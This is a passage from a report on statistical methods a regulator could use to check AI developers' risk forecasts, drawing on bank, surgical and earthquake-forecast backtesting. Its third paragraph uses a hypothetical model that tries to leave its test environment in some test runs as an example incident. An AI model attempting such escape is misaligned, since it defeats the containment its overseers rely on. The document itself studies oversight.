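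### Graded outcomes

A regulator can ask how much of something will happen instead of whether it will happen. *Ordinal outcome analysis improves the detection of between-hospital differences in outcome* (Ceyisakar, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2021) simulated hospitals that differed in quality, using data on real patients with strokes or head injuries. For the stroke patients, a graded scale of recovery detected as many of the differences with 73 patients per hospital as a yes-or-no measure of death or severe disability did with 200.

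The gain from a graded scale depends on what the yes-or-no measure leaves out. When the researchers instead split patients into roughly equal groups with good and bad outcomes, the graded scale reduced the number of patients needed by at most 13% in one data set and 32% in the other. It helped most when the yes-or-no measure recorded only a rarer outcome and grouped all other patients together. A graded measure of AI incidents is similarly useful if it distinguishes between cases that would otherwise all count as "No".

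For example, a developer could forecast how often a model will try to leave its test environment, instead of whether it will succeed. If the developer forecasts 0.1% and the model tries in 30 of 10,000 test runs, the regulator can see within days that attempts were three times as frequent as forecast. But all of those runs involve one model, so together they reveal little more about the developer's forecasting than a single comparison would. Another 10,000 runs would measure that model's behavior more precisely, but the regulator would learn more about whether the developer tends to be optimistic from a forecast for the next model.

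Some of Abaluck's validation events are already measured on a scale, including benchmark scores and how much a model can speed up the training of another model. On one such task, Anthropic reported a speedup of about 52 times for its Claude Mythos Preview model, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. If a developer had forecast 10 times, this single result would have shown that it had clearly underestimated its model's abilities. That error is relevant to many dangers, but the developer might still judge the risk of a security breach correctly.

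Graded outcomes are also harder to judge. Ceyisakar and colleagues note that even extensively trained medical staff misclassify patients more often on a graded scale than on a yes-or-no one. A developer that grades its own incidents could make its forecasts look accurate by choosing the lower of two plausible grades each time. The regulator could check for this by having outsiders regrade a sample of incidents without seeing the developer's forecasts.

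## Bayesian estimates of a developer's track record

Even with pooling, a regulator may have to decide how far to trust a developer after only a handful of events. Suppose a developer's reported probabilities add up to 0.5 events over five years, and two events occur. If its figures were right, the chance of two or more events would be 9%, so the developer passes a count test with a 5% false-alarm rate. But it had four times as many events as it forecast, and the regulator still has to decide how much to trust its next forecast.

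A Bayesian analysis estimates how biased the developer probably is, instead of testing whether the regulator can reject its figures. The regulator starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the ratio of true to reported risk, and updates it to a posterior as events happen. A ratio of 1 means the developer's figures are right, and an optimistic reporter's ratio is its optimism factor k. This method gives an answer even with very few events, but that answer depends heavily on the prior. The worked examples below assume independent events and one ratio for all of a developer's forecasts.

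### Updating the ratio

If the ratio is r and the developer's reported probabilities add up to E, the number of events approximately follows a Poisson distribution with an average of rE. The chance of n events is then proportional to r^n × e^(−rE). A convenient prior is the gamma distribution, written Gamma(a, b), which has an average of a/b and a density proportional to r^(a−1) × e^(−br). Multiplying the two expressions gives

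r^(a+n−1) × e^(−(b+E)r),

which is another gamma distribution, Gamma(a + n, b + E). To update the prior, the regulator therefore adds the number of events to a and the sum of the reported probabilities to b. The average ratio becomes (a + n)/(b + E).

A Gamma(a, b) prior works like an earlier record in which the developer forecast b events and a occurred. With Gamma(2, 2), the regulator starts as if it had seen two events where the developer had forecast two. The new record adds two events against a forecast of 0.5, so the mean estimate of the ratio of actual to forecast events rises from 1 to 4/2.5, or 1.6. There is a 90% chance that the ratio is between 0.55 and 3.1.

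The next table applies four priors to the same five-year record.

| Prior | Average ratio before | Average ratio after | 90% interval after | Chance that the ratio is above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(20, 20) | 1 | 1.07 | 0.73 to 1.5 | under 0.1% |
| Gamma(2, 2) | 1 | 1.6 | 0.55 to 3.1 | 27% |
| Gamma(0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2.5 | 0.57 to 5.5 | 55% |
| Gamma(6, 2) | 3 | 3.2 | 1.6 to 5.3 | 87% |

Three of these priors have the same average but lead to very different conclusions because they weight the record differently. The record's weight is E/(b + E), which is 2% for Gamma(20, 20), 20% for Gamma(2, 2) and 50% for Gamma(0.5, 0.5). A developer would presumably prefer Gamma(20, 20), while a critic who expects threefold optimism might choose Gamma(6, 2).

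More data would reduce the disagreement between the priors. With a record ten times as long (20 events against a forecast of 5), the last three priors would give averages of 3.1, 3.7 and 3.7, but Gamma(20, 20) would still give only 1.6. Collecting that record would take 50 years at the same rate of events.

### Who sets the prior

Using a fixed rule to choose the prior is one way to avoid arguments about it. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, observe that most Bayesian analyses in practice use "noninformative" priors chosen this way, even though the dominant philosophy treats a prior as a personal judgment. The statistician Harold Jeffreys, who devised some of the best-known rules, first saw such priors as unique representations of ignorance but later thought people should choose them by convention.

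A formal rule for choosing a prior can still give an unrealistic answer. In *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Atwood (1994) wanted vague priors because people with various agendas would challenge any risk assessment. But Jeffreys' prior for the probability that a piece of equipment fails has a mean of one half, which Atwood calls ridiculous for a safety system. When failures are rare, the data may be too sparse to correct this. For our developer, Jeffreys' rule gives a mean ratio of 5, higher than the observed ratio of 4.

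Atwood's method requires the analyst to choose a realistic average, then uses the vaguest prior with that average. For event rates, this is a gamma distribution with a = 0.5, which carries as much information as half an event. If the regulator assumes that the developer's figures are right on average, the result is the Gamma(0.5, 0.5) prior in the table.

The NRC used priors of this kind in an index of how reliably nuclear plants' safety systems work, which it tested at 20 reactors. The industry's draft guidance based its priors and performance baselines on failure rates that were supposed to represent 1995 to 1997. The NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results* (2005) found that the data came from the 1970s to the early 1990s, when failure rates were two to four times higher than current ones. Using these older averages would have made the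 plants' performance look better than it was.

The index also has to allow for reliability that changes over time, so it uses only the latest three years of data and starts each calculation from the same prior. A regulator could do the same for AI developers, whose risks and management can change quickly, but the prior would then always influence the estimate. If a developer forecasts 0.1 events a year, its forecasts total only 0.3 events over three years, and even the vague Gamma(0.5, 0.5) prior has 62% of the weight.

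### Weighing honest against optimistic figures

A regulator can also publish the strength of the evidence separately from its prior. Suppose an honest reporter's probabilities add up to 2.5 events, and an optimistic reporter with k = 3 answers the same questions with a total of 0.83. If the honest reporter's expected total is λ, the likelihood ratio in its favor after n events is

k^n × e^(−λ(1 − 1/k)).

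Each event multiplies the ratio by three, and the exponential term lowers it as the expected total grows. With no events, the ratio is 0.19, which favors the optimistic figures by 5.3 to 1. With three events, the ratio favors the honest figures by 5.1 to 1.

A regulator can use the same calculation to judge whether a single developer that has reported a total of 0.83 has given correct figures or has k = 3. The regulator multiplies the prior odds that k = 3 by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds. The table shows the results for prior probabilities of 10% and 50% that k = 3.

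| Events | Strength of evidence | Chance of k = 3, from 10% | Chance of k = 3, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 to 1 for the developer's figures | 2% | 16% |
| 1 | 1.8 to 1 for the developer's figures | 6% | 36% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 1 for k = 3 | 16% | 63% |
| 3 | 5.1 to 1 for k = 3 | 36% | 84% |
| 4 | 15 to 1 for k = 3 | 63% | 94% |
| 5 | 46 to 1 for k = 3 | 84% | 98% |

The two regulators agree on the strength of the evidence, but the less suspicious one needs two more events to reach the same conclusion. If the developer does have k = 3, there is still a 29% chance of one event or none, which would wrongly favor the developer's figures.

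When the developer is optimistic, the log likelihood ratio grows on average by ln k − 1 + 1/k per expected event, which is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here for rare events. Dividing ln 20 (about 3.0) by this number gives the expected number of events needed for the average evidence to reach 20 to 1.

| Optimism factor (k) | Expected events needed | Years at 0.5 expected events a year |
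|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5 | 31 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 14 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 7 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 4 |

These are averages, and the actual evidence is often weaker. After 6.9 expected events, a developer with k = 3 has only a 54% chance of a record that favors optimism by at least 20 to 1. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 15 expected events, or 30 years.

The count test needed only 9.1 expected events for 80% power because its standard of proof is lower than it sounds. In the earlier example, a developer whose forecasts totalled 3 expected events failed the test when seven occurred. Seven events are only 5.4 times as probable if k = 3 as if the developer's figures are right. A regulator that initially put the chance of k = 3 at 10% would therefore raise it to only 38%, even though the developer had failed a test with a false-alarm rate below 5%.

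### Learning from other developers

A hierarchical model estimates each developer's ratio partly from the other developers' records. It treats the ratios as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's average and spread along with the ratios themselves. This pulls each estimate toward the group average, most strongly when the developer has little data or the developers seem to differ little.

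For example, suppose six developers each forecast a total of 0.5 events over five years and have 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and 4 events. The group has nine events and forecast three, so its ratio of actual to forecast events is 3. The next table keeps the group average at 3 and compares a narrow spread, where the standard deviation of the developers' true ratios is about a third of their average, with a wide spread, where it equals the average.

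| Events | Developer's own observed-to-expected ratio | Estimate, narrow spread | Estimate, wide spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 3.7 | 6.0 |

With a narrow spread, the regulator would distrust all six developers almost equally, including the two with no incidents. With a wide spread, it would mostly trust those two and focus on the developer with four incidents. The data barely help it choose between these assumptions, since the six counts are only 1.3 times as probable with the narrow spread as with the wide one.

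The spread between groups is hard to estimate when there are few groups. Gelman (2006) demonstrates this in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* with data on test-coaching programs at eight US schools. A flat prior on the spread gave reasonable results for all eight schools, but with only three of them, the estimates included implausibly large differences between schools. Gelman fixed this with a weakly informative prior that made very large spreads less likely. He recommends caution with flat priors when there are fewer than about five groups.

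Six developers are just above that number, but their records may be much sparser than the schools' data. Gelman also notes that the data can never rule out a spread of zero, so a prior concentrated near zero can dominate the result. One supposedly noninformative prior did this even with all eight schools. A regulator using a hierarchical model therefore still has to choose a prior, but now for how much developers differ.

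These estimates can also be unfair. A regulator could tell an honest developer with no incidents that its true risk is probably 2.6 times what it reported, mainly because its competitors had incidents. This could be the best available estimate if little distinguishes the companies, but it gives a developer less reason to forecast better than its competitors. The regulator could reduce the problem by widening the spread between developers in the model or by using the group estimate only to decide whom to audit first.

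### Checking the record every year

A regulator is unlikely to wait 18 years to look at the results, but repeating a count test every year gives an honest developer another chance to fail through bad luck. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated this problem with a common test of whether one forecaster's Brier score is better than another's. The test was supposed to have a 5% false-alarm rate with 600 forecasts. When they also allowed it to stop after 150, 300 or 450 forecasts, the rate rose to 12%.

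*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) makes the same point about standard tests of whether events happen as often as forecast. These tests are valid only if the evaluation period is fixed in advance. Both papers solve this with e-values, which measure evidence as winnings from a bet. The regulator starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the developer's figures at odds that would be fair if the figures were right.

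Suppose the developer states 1.67% for each question and the regulator bets as if the true probability were 5%. Its money triples if the event happens and shrinks by 3.4% if it does not. If the developer's figures are right, the average result of each bet is

0.0167 × 3 + 0.9833 × 0.966 = 1,

so the regulator gains nothing on average. In a fair game, a player who starts with one dollar and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. This result is called Ville's inequality. The regulator can therefore look at its winnings as often as it likes and fail the developer as soon as they reach $20, while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

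The winnings equal the likelihood ratio. Henzi and Ziegel show that, of all bets against a stated probability, this one makes the money grow fastest if the bettor's own probability is correct. With ten questions a year, the regulator would reach $20 after three events in the first year, four in the first four years or five in the first seven.

The next table compares three ways of testing a developer with k = 3 and 0.5 expected events a year. The false-alarm rates are for a developer that reports the same figures and is right.

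| Test | False-alarm rate over 20 years | Exposed within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One count test at the end of the period | at most 5% | 24% | 56% | 78% |
| Count test every year | 12% | 41% | 67% | 89% |
| Betting score, checked every year | 2% | 16% | 42% | 74% |

The betting score is slower than a single count test in the early years but almost as powerful after 20 years. It can also expose a reckless developer long before the date a regulator would have chosen for a single test. Henzi and Ziegel say that tests generally have less power if they can be stopped at any time, although Arnold and colleagues found in simulations that their e-values were competitive with existing calibration tests.

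The regulator has to choose its bets in advance. If it bets on k = 3 when the true factor is below about 1.8, its money will tend to shrink in the long run, even if the developer is optimistic. To reduce this risk, the regulator can divide its dollar among bets on several values of k. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, so the 5% limit still holds.

Multiplying the results of successive bets is valid if each forecast is right given everything known when the developer makes it. But if ten yearly questions are open at once and one fault can cause several of the events, the product can grow too fast even when every stated probability is right. The regulator can instead average the ten results within each year and multiply only the yearly averages. This is valid however the events are related, but if they are independent, the evidence against a developer with k = 3 accumulates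 only about a quarter as fast.

Henzi and Ziegel's betting test starts from the hypothesis that the first of two forecasters is at least as good as the second at every point in time, so rejecting it shows only that the second was better at some point. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, argue that this result is often unsurprising. They instead test which forecaster is better on average up to each date, and calculate a range for the average difference that stays valid however often someone checks it. Their method doesn't require the risks to stay constant, which suits a field that changes quickly.

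The method needs a lot of data when forecasters are similar. Choe and Ramdas compared the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The Vegas odds were better, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games. Their main method requires scores with a limited range, so it works with the Brier score but not the ordinary logarithmic score.

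### Acting on a probability of bias

A regulator doesn't have to wait for any of these tests to succeed before it acts. Suppose it wants to audit developers whose true risk is more than twice what they report. If P is the probability that a developer is this biased, an audit is worthwhile when

P × cost of missing a biased developer > (1 − P) × cost of auditing a sound one.

If missing a biased developer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary audit, the regulator should audit whenever P is above 20%. An unnecessary pause might be as harmful as a missed one, which would raise the threshold for a pause to 50%. In the example with two events against a forecast of 0.5, the chance of a ratio above 2 was 27% with Gamma(2, 2) and 55% with Gamma(0.5, 0.5). The regulator would therefore audit under either prior, but order a pause only under Gamma(0.5, 0.5).

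The regulator can also use the estimated ratio to correct later forecasts. Abaluck leaves the exact threshold for intervention to later analysis, but considers immediate action necessary if the risk of an extinction event within a year exceeds 10%. If a forecaster with this record put the risk at 5%, the corrected figure would be 8% with the Gamma(2, 2) prior and 12.5% with the Gamma(0.5, 0.5) prior. This correction is valid only if the forecaster understates catastrophic risks by the same factor as milder ones.

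Developers could object that this penalizes them for the regulator's prior beliefs instead of their own conduct. With the suspicious Gamma(6, 2) prior, a developer that forecast 0.5 events over five years and had none would still have an average ratio of 2.4. Even if it had exactly as many events as it forecast, the average would not fall to 1.5 until it had forecast six events. At 0.1 forecast events a year, that would take 60 years.

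The objection has some force even with a neutral prior. For a given reported total, a Bayesian rule sets the number of events that triggers an audit, so the regulator can calculate how often it would affect honest developers. With a reported total of 0.5 expected events and a 20% threshold for an audit, an audit takes two events under a Gamma(2, 2) prior but only one under Gamma(0.5, 0.5). A developer whose figures are right has a 9% chance of an audit under Gamma(2, 2) and a 39% chance under Gamma(0.5, 0.5). For a developer whose true risk is three times the reported figure (k = 3), the chances are 44% and 78%.

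A significance test also protects honest developers more than it protects the public from optimistic ones. With the same reported total, a count test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags a developer only after three events, so a developer with k = 3 passes 81% of the time.

The NRC had to deal with both false alarms and missed problems in its index for nuclear plants. For an estimated 17% to 24% of the plants' safety systems, one more failure than usual could move the rating from "green" to "white", which brings extra regulatory attention. NRC staff proposed limiting how much the most serious failure could add to the index, so that no single failure could turn the rating white. Of the 77 failures at the pilot plants over three years, eight led to a white rating without this limit and two with it.

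About 11% of systems had the opposite problem. Each failure added so little to the estimated risk of an accident that it would have taken more than 20 failures of any one type of component to change the rating. Staff therefore proposed a separate failing count, which would turn a rating white if a plant had far more failures than expected, regardless of the index. An AI regulator could similarly use Bayesian estimates to decide on audits, require more than one event before imposing a penalty, and set a failing count that applies regardless of its prior.

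## Banks, surgeons and earthquake forecasters: what scoring rare events has shown

Supervisors and researchers in several fields already check the stated risks of rare events against what happened. They usually have far more data than an AI regulator would, but their tests still pass many risk estimates that are badly wrong.

### Banks' trading losses

A bank that sets its capital with its own market-risk model must state each day a loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors call a day with a larger loss an exception, and count the exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. A correct model produces 2.5 exceptions on average. If losses exceed the stated figure on 3% of days, the model has 97% coverage instead of 99%, which corresponds to k = 3.

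The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, part of the global standards for bank supervision, lists the error rates for different thresholds. The table shows three of them.

| Model fails at | Accurate model fails | k = 2 passes | k = 3 passes | k = 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
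| 10 exceptions | under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

If supervisors rejected models at seven exceptions, they would rarely reject an accurate one, but they would wrongly accept 37.5% of models with k = 3. Lowering the threshold to five would cut that to 12.8%, but they would then reject more than one in ten accurate models. No threshold keeps both kinds of error low, so the Committee decided against using a single threshold.

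Instead, it sorts results into three zones. A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, which gives supervisors little reason for concern. A bank with ten or more is in the red zone, which an accurate model reaches less than once in 3,000 tests. In the amber zone between them, the supervisor should encourage the bank to provide more information about its model before acting. A bank with k = 3 has a 13% chance of landing in the green zone, 65% in amber and 22% in red.

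The penalty also rises gradually. Supervisors multiply the model's risk figure by 1.5 in the green zone, 1.70 at five exceptions, 1.92 at nine and 2 in the red zone. The Committee chose these steps to roughly correct the model's error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. If losses followed a normal distribution, the bank's stated loss would then be about 13% too low, and raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.70 offsets this by adding 13%.

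An AI regulator could use the same zones. For other sample sizes, the Committee starts the amber zone at the first count where an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many exceptions or fewer, and the red zone where this chance reaches 99.99%. Suppose a developer with k = 3 has a true rate of 0.5 expected events a year. Over ten years, the true expected number is 5, but the developer reports a total of 1.7. Amber would then start at four events and red at eight. The developer would have a 73% chance of reaching at least amber, compared with a 56% chance of failing the earlier count test, but only a 13% chance of reaching red. An honest developer with the same reported total would reach amber 9% of the time, which is easier to accept if amber leads to a request for information.

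The Committee also had to decide which losses to count. A bank's trading during the day can cause losses the model was never meant to predict, and its fee income can hide losses the model should have predicted. Banks therefore calculate both their actual result for each day and the result they would have had if they had kept the previous evening's positions. Supervisors count the exceptions under each and use the higher number.

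The second calculation addresses the same problem as Abaluck's condition that the developer carries on as planned. A bank can use the day's market prices to work out what an unchanged portfolio would have lost, but a developer that fixes a security weakness usually can't tell whether someone would have exploited it.

Counting exceptions also ignores their size, so even a model with the right number of exceptions could badly understate the largest losses.

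### Banks' default probabilities

Loans provide many more events than trading losses do. A bank that uses its own credit models sorts borrowers into rating grades and estimates the probability that a borrower in each grade will default within a year. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026), a European Banking Authority staff paper, compares these probabilities with defaults on loans to small and medium-sized companies. The data cover 45 EU banks from 2017 to 2024, and the average grade had 3,670 borrowers and 63 defaults a year.

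On average, the banks overestimated defaults. Weighted by the amount lent, their stated probabilities were 1.5 times the actual default rates overall and at least 1.2 times in every year. But in a typical year, about a tenth of the banks stated half the actual rate or less (a k of at least 2). One bank's caution doesn't offset another's losses, so the researchers tested each grade at each bank separately.

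The standard test assumes that borrowers default independently. For a grade with n borrowers and a stated probability of p, the bank fails if the default rate reaches

p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the forecast default probability p is right and defaults are independent, a grade fails the test about 5% of the time. Of the 2,250 yearly results for individual grades, 301 failed, and those grades accounted for 16.7% of the lending.

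Some of these failures reflect small errors. In one grade with 9,493 borrowers, the bank's figure implied 146 defaults and 166 occurred, a ratio of only 1.14. The grade had so many borrowers that this difference was enough to fail the test, and all €29 billion of its lending counted as miscalibrated. An AI regulator would have the opposite problem, since its test could miss a bias ten times as large.

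Other failures may be false alarms, because companies in the same economy tend to default together. Casellina and colleagues correct for this with a model in which a borrower defaults when its financial health falls below a fixed level. Each borrower's health is

√ρ × economy + √(1 − ρ) × own luck,

where ρ measures how strongly borrowers depend on the economy. The state of the economy is ψ times last year's state plus a new shock, so ψ measures how long good and bad times last.

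Suppose a bank has 200 borrowers and correctly states a 5% default probability, so it expects 10 defaults. If defaults are independent, there will be at most 15 in 95% of years. This limit rises to 20 if ρ = 5%, and to 27 if ψ = 80% as well.

The researchers also simulated how often the standard test fails an accurate bank. With a 5% default probability and ρ = 5%, the test wrongly failed the bank 21.9% of the time for a grade with 500 borrowers and 36.8% for one with 10,000. Adding borrowers made the test worse because it treated their defaults as independent, although all the borrowers were exposed to the same economy.

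After the correction, the share of lending in failing grades falls from 16.7% to 3.5% with ρ = 5% and ψ = 80%, or to 2.9% with ρ = 10%. If banks raised the stated probabilities in the failing grades just enough to pass, their main capital ratio of 15.7% would drop by about 0.10 percentage points under the standard test and 0.04 under the corrected one.

The figure of about 3% depends heavily on assumptions. Eight years of data were too few to estimate ρ and ψ, so the researchers took values from earlier studies. Their own data suggested a ψ of about 40%, but they chose 80% to show how far the result could move. They also deliberately let a higher ψ make the economy more variable, to allow for more extreme default rates. In models that hold this variability fixed, ψ has no effect on a one-year test. Interpolating between the paper's results suggests that about 6% of lending would fail with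 variability fixed and ρ = 5%.

The correction also makes real optimism harder to detect. If the bank with 200 borrowers had a true default rate of 10% instead of the stated 5%, it would average about 20 defaults a year, well within the corrected limit of 27.

Combining several years can recover some of this power. One test compares the second-highest of a grade's eight annual default rates with a limit, ignoring the highest so that one exceptional year can't decide the result. With ρ = 5%, this test failed grades holding 16.1% of lending in 2024, while the corrected one-year test failed none. However, it assumes that good and bad years don't persist. If ψ is 40%, its false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 11%.

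### Portfolios with few or no defaults

In at least a quarter of the yearly results, a grade had two or fewer defaults. Some portfolios, such as loans to governments or large banks, may go years without a default. A test can rarely refute a low stated probability of default for such loans, so supervisors can require a cautious estimate instead.

Casellina and colleagues describe one such method, which Benjamin proposed in 2006 while at the UK's financial regulator. It derives a conservative default probability that is consistent with the observed defaults and an assumed correlation. The bank therefore needs a good record to justify a low figure. A backtest instead puts the burden of proof on the supervisor, who can reject a low figure only if the record is bad.

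The simplest version for an AI developer would use the highest risk that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing as few incidents as the developer had. A developer that answered 50 questions over five years and had no incidents would get 5.8% per question. If shared causes made the risk vary from year to year as much as in the earlier example with v = 1, the figure would be about 8%.

This protects the public from optimistic developers but penalizes honest ones. A developer with a true risk of 1% would need about 300 questions without an incident to bring its figure down to 1%. At ten questions a year, that would take 30 years, and the developer would have only a 5% chance of avoiding incidents for that long. The regulator could use a less cautious standard, such as the risk that leaves a 50% chance of no incidents. The figure after the first 50 questions would then be 1.4%. When there are few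 events, the choice of standard would largely determine the result, as a Bayesian prior does.

### Surgeons' death rates

In June 2013, the National Health Service in England first published death rates for individual surgeons. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2013 article in The Lancet warning that the figures could create "false complacency". Some surgeons do so few operations that even a high death rate may not stand out.

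Harrison and colleagues calculated how likely the published figures for six types of surgery in the UK were to reveal a surgeon with a high death rate. The median colon cancer surgeon had done 55 operations in three years. Nationally, 3% of patients died within 90 days, so a typical surgeon would expect 1.65 deaths. A surgeon with three times the normal death rate had about a 20% chance of exceeding the limit for acceptable performance. Raising that chance to 90% would take more than 200 operations, or about 11 years of work for the median surgeon.

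The power was low partly because the limit was harder to exceed than the researchers intended. They aimed for about a 2.5% chance that an average surgeon would exceed it, but for 55 operations their formula requires at least seven deaths, which an average surgeon has only a 0.1% chance of reaching. If surgeons were flagged at five deaths instead, a surgeon with three times the normal death rate would have a 56% chance of being flagged, compared with 2.4% for an average surgeon.

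The lower limit would cause more false alarms. If all 742 colon cancer surgeons in the data were average and had done 55 operations each, about 18 would reach five deaths and only about one would reach seven. An alarm can quickly lead to a surgeon's suspension, which is a reason to use the higher limit. But patients may then take a result in the normal range as evidence that a surgeon is safe. In the published figures, all but one surgeon across the six types of surgery had an acceptable rating.

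The figures are even less informative for safer operations. Hip replacement had a death rate of 0.4%, and surgeons in the data averaged 48 operations. Even a surgeon with five times the normal death rate had less than a 20% chance of exceeding the limit. For weight-loss surgery, the rate was 0.07%, so an average surgeon would expect 0.05 deaths in 75 operations. A surgeon is unlikely to do enough of these operations in a career for even a fivefold excess to be detectable.

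Harrison and colleagues recommend measuring more common outcomes that still matter to patients, such as complications, readmissions and how well patients function after surgery. They would analyze rare outcomes mainly by hospital, and monitor results continuously instead of publishing occasional snapshots.

These remedies have drawbacks. Some common outcomes, such as patient satisfaction, depend more on the hospital than on the surgeon. Hospital totals can hide one bad surgeon among good colleagues, though internal appraisals and feedback from those colleagues may reveal the problem. Continuous monitoring can catch a decline earlier, but it will also lead to reviews of more surgeons who are performing normally.

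Setting a minimum number of operations would not solve the problem either. Three US hospital systems proposed minimums for ten procedures, including 25 hip replacements a year. Such minimums might improve care, but 25 operations a year is still far too few to judge a surgeon by deaths. Death rates after surgery have also been falling, which makes individual surgeons harder to assess.

Surgeons are an imperfect comparison because they don't state their own risks. The test compares each surgeon with a national rate based on hundreds of others, so it can identify an outlier but not a problem that all surgeons share.

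### The Italian earthquake forecasts

Earthquake researchers do state their forecasts in advance. In 2009, an international collaboration began an experiment in which research groups submitted forecasts for Italy to a testing center in Zurich. Taroni, Marzocchi and colleagues reported the results for the first five years in *Prospective CSEP evaluation of 1-day, 3-month, and 5-year earthquake forecasts* (2018). The five-year forecasts covered earthquakes of about magnitude 5 and above, and the one-day and three-month forecasts covered those of about magnitude 4 and above. One test checked the total number of earthquakes, and the others checked their locations and magnitudes. The next table shows how many forecasts failed each test at the 1% level.

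| Test | Five-year forecasts (14 earthquakes) | Three-month forecasts (93 earthquakes) | One-day forecasts (97 earthquakes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 6 of 19 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Location | 11 of 19 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Magnitude | 0 of 19 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 4 |

All 19 five-year forecasts predicted too few earthquakes, between 35% and 88% of the actual number. Those that predicted 46% or less failed the number test, and those that predicted 54% or more passed, so with 14 earthquakes, a forecast had to be too low by a factor of about two to fail. With 93 earthquakes, the test could also reject forecasts that were too low by a factor of 1.5.

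The six failures are less conclusive than they look, because ten of the 14 earthquakes belonged to a single sequence in the Emilia region in 2012. Counting that sequence as one event would reduce the total to five, almost exactly the number in the lowest forecast. The forecasters could not use this to excuse the result, because they had agreed to forecast every earthquake, including aftershocks. But Taroni and colleagues used a 1% significance level instead of the usual 5% because their tests assumed that earthquakes are independent, which aftershocks are not.

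The Poisson assumption made a large difference in an earlier trial on historical data. In *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts*, one forecast consistently predicted too few earthquakes. Under that assumption, it failed the number test in four of five separate decades. With limits that allowed for overdispersion, it passed in all five and failed only over much longer periods.

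The magnitude test is the most relevant to catastrophic risk because it checks whether a forecast has the right ratio of severe to mild events. In the trial run, all 12 forecasts passed it over every period up to 57 years, the longest of which included 83 earthquakes. Four failed over 106 years, with 183 earthquakes, because they had put too little probability on the largest ones and three earthquakes above magnitude 7 had occurred.

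Seismologists describe this ratio with a number called b. Earthquakes become 10^b times rarer with each extra unit of magnitude, or ten times rarer if b is 1. One of the four failing models used a b of 1.2 in the later experiment. If the true value is 1, that model would understate the number of magnitude 7 earthquakes by a factor of 2.5, even if it had the right number at magnitude 5.

Smaller earthquakes can reveal this error much sooner. Two of the three-month forecasts also had a b of 1.2, and five years of earthquakes of about magnitude 4 and above were enough to reject that value. This works because the same law holds across a wide range of magnitudes. AI researchers know of no such law connecting minor incidents to catastrophes.

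The location test found many errors, in some cases because of a single event. Two forecasts failed for 1998 to 2002 because of a magnitude 5.4 earthquake north of Sicily, in a small area where they had expected about one hundred-millionth of an earthquake. Another model had ruled out earthquakes above magnitude 6.25 in part of western Sicily, where a magnitude 6.4 earthquake had killed several hundred people in 1968. An AI regulator could likewise quickly refute a claim that an incident is practically impossible if the incident happened, but would find it much harder to expose a developer that divides every risk by three.

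Some failures were technical mistakes. Several groups in the trial run had calibrated their forecasts on the wrong magnitude scale, and the organizers let groups resubmit. In the main experiment, a software error made one of the one-day models predict 342 times as many earthquakes as occurred. Its developers fixed the error, but the rules didn't allow the corrected version to replace the original in the results. A trial run could help AI developers find such errors before a regulator treats them as evidence of bias.

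### Which earthquake forecast was best?

One five-year forecast ranked first among its peers on all three scores, even though it had predicted only 54% of the earthquakes, because it put them in the right places. Taroni and colleagues also reported that it was significantly better than every other five-year forecast on a standard comparison test in earthquake research.

Brehmer and colleagues later found that this test calculates chance variation incorrectly. It estimates the variation only from places and periods with earthquakes, although the scores also depend on those without, and it ignores that earthquakes tend to cluster. They demonstrated the problem with two artificial forecasters that were equally good by design. Each day, they randomly chose which forecaster received which of two models' forecasts. A valid test's p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but this test's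 were not.

When forecasts overlap, the test can easily produce too many false alarms, finding a difference between forecasters who are equally good. If the scores from the seven forecasts that include each earthquake moved together, treating them as independent would make the estimated uncertainty about 2.6 times too small. This error alone would raise the false-alarm rate from the nominal 5% to about 46%.

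A corrected test on 15 years of Italian data found significant differences between the models in seven of ten pairs. One of the best models generally gave higher forecasts than the others. It usually scored worst in weeks without earthquakes and often scored best in weeks with them. A regulator that judged this model on a few quiet weeks would have ranked it last, even though it was also among the best calibrated.

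The Italian experiment gave more encouraging results after ten years. Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy*, found that the models' rankings were stable over time, and they suggest that ten years of Italian data can be enough to distinguish good forecasts from poor ones. The best models used information about faults and more than a century of earthquake records, but none adequately described how earthquakes cluster in space.

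### Where AI developers differ

All of these tests depend on how many events occur. The next table shows how long a developer with 0.5 expected events a year would take to reach the same number.

| Case | Events | Years for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Median colon cancer surgeon with three times the normal death rate, three years | 5 | 10 |
| Trading model with k = 3, one year | 7.5 | 15 |
| Italian five-year forecasts | 14 | 28 |
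| Average rating grade, one year | 63 | 126 |

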